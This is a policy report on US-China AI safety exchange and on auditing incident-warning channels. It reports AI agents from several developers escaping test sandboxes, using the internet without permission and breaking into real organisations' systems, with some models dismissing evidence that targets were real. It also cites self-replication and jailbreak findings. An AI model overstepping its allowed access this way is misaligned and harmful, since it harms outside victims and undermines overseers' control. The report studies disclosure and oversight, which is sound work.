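Nuclear cooperation between the United States and China began well. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that after the political opening of the early 1970s, American scientists were eager to resume contact and Chinese scientists were eager to learn. The United States was then far ahead in every part of the field, so most of the knowledge went from the Americans to the Chinese. In AI the gap is a matter of months, so American developers could learn more from their Chinese counterparts than American nuclear scientists did.

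According to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear threats, the United States and China opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago, but strategic competition has since derailed official engagement. Experts from the two countries have kept talking through a series of unofficial meetings that began in 2018, including one at the centre in July 2026.

Nuclear terrorism is one subject that has kept US and Chinese experts in contact. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that worked with Chinese nuclear experts on this and other threats from 2014 to 2020. Neither government wants terrorists to have a nuclear bomb. AI experts could start from a similar shared fear, such as terrorists using a downloaded model to make a biological weapon.

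### Which areas of AI safety suit cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to judge a proposed exchange before it begins. They ask about four risks:

- The work might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions better may also make it more powerful.
- It might help the rival more than the leader.
- It might expose other national secrets. To estimate what AI could do to a country's power grid, researchers may need to know where the grid is weak.
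- It might give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

The paper then rates four areas of work against these risks.

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
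| Verification, such as checking how much computing power a company used | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations, or tests of what a model can do | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure, such as shared computers for research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that protocols and verification are the easier areas, though they don't rule out the other two. Protocols are easier because they mostly record what both sides already know. Verification confirms a claim that one side has already made, so inspectors can often check it without learning much else. The paper compares this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution.

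These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and the paper covers only the risks of cooperation. Shared research computers might be worth more than another protocol despite the greater risk. The low ratings also depend on careful choices within each area. For instance, inspectors who enter a data centre to count chips may also see its security systems.

### Four things a developer might send

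The criteria are more useful when a developer applies them to one message at a time. The ratings of the four items below are this report's own judgements, based on the paper's criteria. They include "high", a rating the paper never uses.

| Item | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
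| Evaluation method | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Minimal for deception, high for weapons | Minimal to moderate |
| Safeguard design | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate |
| Dangerous capability result | Moderate to high | Moderate to high | High if it includes the method | High if it includes the method |

An incident notice is the safest kind of risk information to send because it can give the time, the affected systems, what the model did and whether the behavior has stopped, without describing how the model works. The main danger is that the recipient uses the notice to attack a system that is still vulnerable, so the sender should leave out unrepaired flaws unless the recipient has to fix them.

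Some evaluation methods are safer to share than others. A test of whether a model deceives its users contains few secrets and could improve Chinese models in a way that benefits everyone. A test of whether a model can help make biological weapons may contain expert knowledge about making them, and may also reveal how to get the best performance out of a model. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which testers used and which also improved results in ordinary use.

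A safeguard seems like the closest parallel to a nuclear lock, but the Soviet Union kept the weapons it locked, whereas anyone who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can remove a filter around it. American help with filters would therefore protect only the versions that Chinese companies run themselves. Attackers could also learn from that help how to get past similar filters on American models.

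Some safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model resisted their attempts to teach it the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of text. Chinese developers of open-weight models, who can already read about this work, would find a method like this especially useful.

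Dangerous capability results need the most care because a rival who learns of them knows what to try, even without the method. The weaknesses in old encryption are already public, so mentioning them to China would reveal nothing, but sending the method for exploiting them would help Chinese intelligence carry out attacks. The advice to replace old encryption is also useful to Chinese banks and is already available on American government websites.

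### How the official dialogue began

The current talks are the second attempt. Fudan University traces the first to a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in San Francisco in November 2023, which led to talks in Geneva in May 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that White House and State Department officials represented the US, and the Foreign Ministry's North America department led the Chinese side. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

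The Geneva channel did not survive the change of US president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed. A new channel will probably last longer if permanent officials run it and regularly speak to their counterparts.

Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in May 2026, when they agreed in Beijing to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They signed nothing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. By July the US had chosen Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead its delegation, Quartz (2026) reported. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

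Bessent is senior enough to speak for the president, but the Treasury does not test AI models. The talks took place alongside trade negotiations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could also interrupt them.

### What the September texts contain

The two governments announced their agreement at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical. Each uses a few short sentences to create a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

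The American and Chinese texts differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November". The White House also used Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The word choice is probably only stylistic, but a literal reader could think that the American text covers only the most powerful systems.

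*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met. On November 10, Bessent described the line as a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither text defines what counts as an incident.

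A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Nuclear safety offers a more precise precedent. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others when an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and affect their safety. The notice must include the time, place and nature of the accident. An AI version could cover any incident in which a model causes, or is likely to cause, harm in the other country, and could list the facts to send within the first few hours.

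A channel also has to work when the two governments are angry with each other. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary. An AI incident could cause similar anger. Routine test messages would help, since staff who are in contact every month are more likely to answer in a crisis. In the September agreement, which also covered AI, the two countries promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

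### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported a warm meeting that left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. Trump publicly rejected global AI regulation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

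The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) added that neither side had explained how it would work.

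"Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike or only that someone switched the system on. Until the governments agree on a meaning, neither can accuse the other of breaking the promise.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate November session of the AI dialogue, or whether the leaders' meeting took its place.

### Routes outside government

Scientists can discuss dangers that officials find too sensitive. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western researchers since 2023, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. Participants at the 2024 meeting in Venice identified verification as a subject for joint work. Participants sign the dialogues' published statements as individuals, so the statements do not bind any company or government.

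Published research reaches the most people and usually needs no export licence. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American researchers, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. Journals and conferences are too slow for an emergency, but a developer can put a paper online in a day.

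| Route | What is in writing | Who takes part | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Brief matching announcements from September | Government officials; Bessent leads for the US | Talks in September; a separate November session is unconfirmed |
| Incident channel | One sentence in each announcement | Unknown | No confirmed alert |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Nothing that either side has published | The two presidents | None that outsiders can check |
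| Scientists' meetings | Statements that bind nobody | Researchers acting as individuals | Several meetings since 2023 |
| Published research | The papers themselves | Anyone | Constant |

No AI company has a stated role in the first three routes. A US developer that wants to use the incident channel would have to persuade American officials to send its warning.

### What Chinese developers disclose

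Chinese companies have made safety promises similar to those of American ones. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Later that year, 17 companies signed voluntary commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

DeepSeek has also published unflattering results about its own model. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), it rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to a 2024 OpenAI model's, and acknowledged that jailbreaks could produce dangerous content. Adding a filtering system made the model safer. DeepSeek can use one in its own service, but people who download R1 have to add their own.

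Chinese research institutes have gone further. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University gave two models software tools and told them to copy themselves. Meta's Llama succeeded in 50% of attempts and Alibaba's Qwen in 90%. The result is less alarming than the title, because the models were following instructions and did not have to break into another computer. The paper is still a good example of useful disclosure, because the researchers reported a danger in an American model and a worse result for a Chinese one.

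Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and American models for seven dangers, including cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that none had crossed its "red lines" by July 2025. American developers can compare such results with their own. The reports are less useful as warnings, because institutes usually test models that people can already download, and few outsiders can know what Chinese companies discover before release.

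### What Chinese officials say

Chinese official language about AI risk has become much stronger. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

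Sheehan's judgement matters because *Qiushi* shows officials which views are acceptable. After such an essay, a Chinese scientist or company can discuss the danger of losing control of AI with less fear of seeming disloyal. But the essay doesn't oblige anyone to share findings with Americans.

China's economic planning agency also said on November 3 that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). GLM-5.3 has weak safeguards, so these standards could help foreigners too if they cover open-weight models before release.

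Other Chinese sources see the talks as a contest. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators claimed that the US had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Anyone who believes this will probably suspect that an American safety warning is meant to slow China down.

### The case against exchange

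The strongest objection is that China will take whatever helps it compete and give little in return. Its nuclear industry is some evidence for this. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that China built that industry to a considerable extent by systematically acquiring foreign technology, that officials put growth ahead of safety, and that regulators could not keep up. If the same is true of AI, American help would make China stronger without making it more careful.

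Safety help can also backfire when it works. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a Chinese AI accident that would do the United States 1,000 units of harm. American help reduces the risk per use by a third, so the annual chance falls to 2% and the expected harm to the US falls by 10 units a year. If the help also strengthens China in ways that do the US 4 units of harm, the exchange still looks worthwhile.

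But Chinese companies may use the models more because they are safer. If use grows by 30%, the chance of an accident rises to 2.6% and the US saves only 4, which just covers the cost. If use grows by 50%, the chance is back to 3%, so the US bears the cost of 4 and saves nothing. Nobody knows how much extra use a particular safeguard would cause, so a developer cannot dismiss this problem.

After the accusations of copying, a US developer might also reasonably hesitate to trust Chinese companies with a private warning. China's reporting rules add to the risk, because even an engineer who wants to keep the warning confidential may have to report it to the authorities.

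These objections are convincing against sharing detailed help with safeguards or dangerous capability results. They are much weaker against sending an incident notice, which gives the recipient almost nothing to copy and does not make the recipient's models safer to use more widely. A notice that prevents retaliation also benefits the sender, even if China never sends one in return.

Openness can also benefit both sides. Bucknall and colleagues describe how a research laboratory that Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998 helped to build China's AI industry. In 2015 a team there invented deep residual networks, a design that greatly improved AI in every country, including the United States. An opponent of exchange would answer, correctly, that the laboratory also helped to create today's rival.

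The best policy is probably to exchange incident notices and general protocols now, and postpone detailed technical help until the two sides have a record of using the channel honestly. If China repeatedly ignores or exploits the notices, the US can stop sending them without having lost much.

### Getting a warning to China

A developer should first consider whether it can publish the warning. If the warning is safe for everyone to read, as with "long role-play weakens many models' safeguards", a public post in English and Chinese avoids the licence problem and treats every company equally.

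A warning that isn't safe to publish should go to US officials with a request to pass it on. The developer can draft a version for China that leaves out the method, and ask for confirmation that someone has sent it. For an accident that is already causing harm in China, the first message might contain only five facts:

- when the incident began, in Beijing time
- which systems in China it has affected
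- that an American company's model caused it, and not a US government operation
- whether the model has stopped, and how to block it if not
- the name and number of an official who can answer questions

Officials should check the third fact before sending it, because China would be unlikely to believe a later notice if an earlier one proved false.

Direct contact with a Chinese developer makes sense mainly for a flaw in that developer's own model. Counsel has to check the export rules and the Entity List before anyone sends technical details. The sender should also include only what it would be willing to let Chinese intelligence read. If the model is open-weight, a fix won't reach the copies that people have already downloaded, so defenders elsewhere need a warning too.

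## Checking whether risk information reaches those who need it

A developer that warns a competitor, an agency or a foreign company often doesn't learn whether anyone acted. An auditor or official can find out by comparing dates and outcomes. In 2026, AI agents from four American developers entered real outside systems during tests, and the companies published enough dates to show how quickly news of such an event spreads. The US government also has years of figures on an older warning system, though some of those figures make the system seem to have worked much better than it did.

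### Five things to measure

The auditor needs a log of every case. It should show when the first sign of trouble appeared, when the company confirmed the problem, when it first notified each outsider and when the problem was fixed, along with each recipient's reply.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from discovery to first notice | Whether the sender speaks promptly | The sender chooses which day counts as "discovery" |
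| Time from notice to repair | Whether warnings lead to fixes | An average leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Share of recipients that acted | Whether the warning was usable | Recipients without the flaw have nothing to do |
| Share of notices that were new to recipients | Whether the channel adds anything | Recipients may claim that they already knew |
| Leaks | Whether members can keep a secret | Members may share nothing worth leaking |

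Suppose members fixed five flaws in two days each and have left five others open for two months. The average repair time is two days, because it leaves out the open flaws. The share of flaws fixed within a week, which is half, describes the channel much better.

To measure how many companies acted on a warning, an auditor should divide the number that fixed the flaw by the number that had it, not by the number that received the warning. If 30 companies receive a warning, six have the flaw and three of those fix it, the share is 50% rather than 10%. The auditor should also repeat the test for the flaw instead of accepting a company's word that it made the repair.

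A company that receives a warning may say it already knew about the flaw because admitting otherwise would be embarrassing, so the auditor should check the company's dated records. Even if the company did know, the warning can be useful because it confirms that someone else has found the same flaw.

A developer can meet a legal deadline by reporting to a state office within 72 hours while competitors and victims hear nothing. Outsiders can't calculate any of the five measures for the Frontier Model Forum's channel, because the forum has reported improvements without giving dates or counts.

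### A harmless test notice

An exchange can check its channel before an emergency by sending members a notice that asks them to do something small and safe.

1. The exchange chooses an awkward time, such as Saturday evening, and tells one senior person at each company in advance so that nobody raises a false alarm.
2. It sends the usual recipients ten harmless prompts and a code word that is different for each company. They have to run the prompts on their current model and return the code word.
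3. It records when each company opened the notice and when it finished.
4. Over the following months, it searches for the code words outside the channel to trace any leak.

Suppose six companies finish after 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 60 hours. The median is two hours, but criminals with a working jailbreak could use the slowest company's model for 60 hours. The exchange should therefore report the slowest time as well as the median.

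A test notice can't show whether members would send an embarrassing warning of their own. Staff may also recognise a drill and respond faster than usual, or learn to ignore such notices if they get too many. Some tests should therefore start inside a company. A manager could give the engineer on duty a mock sign of trouble and time how long it takes to reach someone with the authority to warn outsiders. OpenAI had this kind of problem in the summer of 2026.

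### What OpenAI knew before it told Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI's agents broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face stopped them without knowing whose they were. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

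OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to discover what had happened. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and announced it publicly on July 21 (OpenAI, 2026).

The length of OpenAI's delay in telling Hugging Face depends heavily on which date an auditor counts from. The dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

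| Starting point | Date | Days until July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission | About May 26 | 55 |
| Staff traced an alert to agents in a cybersecurity test | June 27 | 23 |
| Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal system | July 5 | 15 |
| The break-in at Hugging Face began | July 11 | 9 |
| The alert that led to the discovery | July 19 | 1 |

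(Tom's Hardware counted ten days, apparently up to the public announcement.)

OpenAI could choose the last row and describe its response as excellent. The first three dates came before the break-in, so OpenAI had nothing to tell Hugging Face yet, but they were chances to prevent the break-in. On June 27 the staff on duty advised that the test could continue. After the July 5 discovery, OpenAI took the affected system offline and reported a flaw in it to the supplier within a day. It restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again on July 8.

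OpenAI admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also said that the leaders responsible for detecting incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' activity in early July. Some employees had the information, but the people in charge did not keep the tests shut down as a result. Faster contact between companies would not have fixed this problem inside OpenAI.

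Some people may also hear later than the date of the first notice suggests. On July 28, OpenAI said its models had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it was still notifying service owners.

### How the other disclosures followed

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI's incident prompted the search. By July 24, Anthropic had found three cases in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. It notified the organisations on Monday, July 27, at least 88 days after the earliest case. The two it could reach at first had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

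All three cases came from tests by the same contractor, Irregular. Anthropic also told Irregular about them on July 27, and on July 29 Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar case involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI's public disclosure had led a competitor to search its own records, and eight days later OpenAI learned of another incident involving its own models.

On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had disclosed (The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026). On September 18, Google confirmed three break-ins. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026) that the contractor had notified all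 the relevant developers in late July, which the table takes to mean July 27 to 31.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | Public disclosure | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 21 | 1 day |
| Anthropic, three cases | April or later | July 24 | July 30 | 6 days |
| OpenAI, Irregular's test | Not stated | July 29 | August 4 | 6 days |
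| Meta | Not stated | Late July | August 5 | 5–9 days |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | September 9 | 9–39 days |
| Google, three cases | May | Late July | September 18 | 49–53 days |

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and missed the fourth case, which was the oldest. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A company that searches harder will usually find more incidents, so an official who ranks developers by how many incidents they disclose would penalize those that search more thoroughly.

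Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. In July it mainly blamed the test set-up, but by September it had concluded that its models had dismissed evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. If it had waited for this analysis before telling anyone, the victims would have learned of the break-ins 44 days later. An auditor should credit an early notice even if the sender later has to revise it.

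### What the sequence says about private channels

Anthropic started its search because of a public announcement. It is unknown whether OpenAI also warned competitors through the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI went public only a day after it linked its agents to the break-in, which left little time to warn competitors privately first. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for more details. They would have had less reason to ask if they had already received those details privately.

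If OpenAI had privately warned other developers on July 5 to check whether their test agents could reach the internet, Anthropic might have started its search 18 days sooner.

A warning doesn't guarantee action. After OpenAI's widely reported announcement, Britain's AISI ran a test from July 25 to 28 in which agents tried and failed to attack real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps a public list of these incidents. OpenAI reported that AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. That response was fast, but the detection came up to three days after the activity began.

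Irregular's private notices reached several competitors within days, and the contractor says it fixed the known problems weeks before Google spoke publicly. But each developer decided for itself whether to tell the public. Google had decided not to, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), and confirmed the break-ins only when The Wall Street Journal was about to report them.

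Google justified its silence by saying that its model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the target as real. Google also contacted the affected companies, so any known flaws were probably fixed despite its silence. But Google was judging its own conduct, and outsiders did not get evidence about how often models go after real targets and when they stop. In August, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) had already released a letter to Meta calling for federal disclosure obligations, which could stop companies from making such decisions themselves.

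Another reason to publish risk information is that it can then reach potential victims. In September, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems after reports about other wikis and found activity by OpenAI's agents that began on May 12. It announced this almost five months after the activity began. Neither RubyGems nor the Wikimedia Foundation belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so a warning shared only with the forum's members would not have reached them.

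Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* on September 16 that OpenAI was introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. Whether it works will depend on how quickly a junior employee's concern reaches someone who can stop a test.

### The August letter

On August 27, a day after admitting that it could have reacted sooner, OpenAI joined Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations in an open letter on defence against AI-enabled hacking. The signatories asked organisations to make cyber defence "an immediate leadership priority" and to fix weaknesses in their own software, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve*. They also wanted governments to coordinate their communication with industry, and leading AI companies to give defenders of critical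 infrastructure access to AI, training and money.

The letter set no binding commitments, so an auditor could not use it to show that a signatory had failed. A developer could make a measurable promise of its own, such as to tell affected organisations within 24 hours of linking its agents to a break-in and to publish its record each year. OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face would probably have met that 24-hour limit, but Anthropic's three-day wait over a weekend would have missed it.

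### The record of Automated Indicator Sharing

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is a free US government service that sends out technical clues about cyberattacks, such as suspicious network addresses, within moments of receiving them. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, created it in 2016 under the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), which audits AIS, gives the following figures in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

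| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation in AIS fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general partly blamed CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that contribute data, The Record reported. The volume of data shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022 because one federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns about moving its data into AIS, according to The Washington Times (2024).

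The recovery in 2024 also depended on one contributor, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants and 83% in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million indicators, a rise of roughly 40% instead of almost tenfold. It contributed about 4.4 million indicators to each collection, which suggests that the official total counts many of them twice.

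Even the figures for 2020, the programme's best year, were misleading. Membership had grown, but DHS OIG (2022) found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Defense One (2022) reported that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act. The inspector general blamed the system's limited functions, staff shortages and external factors.

DHS OIG checked 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 and judged that CISA had shared all of them promptly and adequately. But CISA officials said participants had more trouble sorting the data than handling its volume. A hospital, for example, has little use for a long list of indicators if it can't tell which ones concern hospitals. CISA now attaches a score to each indicator so that recipients can filter them.

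The auditors approached 135 AIS participants. Only 10 replied, and they said AIS was useful, so the share of satisfied participants among the 135 could be anywhere from 7% to 100%. An auditor of an AI channel should also interview companies that have left, since they are the most likely to know what is wrong with it.

AI developers exchange far fewer warnings than AIS does, and their warnings are more detailed, so their channel may never have AIS's sorting problem. But it could depend even more heavily than AIS on one contributor, because the Frontier Model Forum has only six members. If one company supplied most of the warnings and then left after a commercial dispute, the channel could fail almost immediately.

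### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists or victims report incidents before the developer does | Weak monitoring, or alerts that never reach senior staff | Test the internal route with a mock alert |
| "Discovery" is always a day or two before the notice | The company counts from confirmation | Record the date of the first sign as well |
| Volume jumps or collapses within a year | One contributor joined or left | Publish the largest contributor's share |
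| Recipients open warnings but change nothing | The warnings lack context | Include a test, a suggested fix and a contact |
| Repairs look fast, but the same flaws stay open | The average covers only finished repairs | Report the share fixed within a week and the oldest open case |
| Nothing leaks, and members send very little | Members keep sensitive findings to themselves | Compare the log with incidents that later became public |
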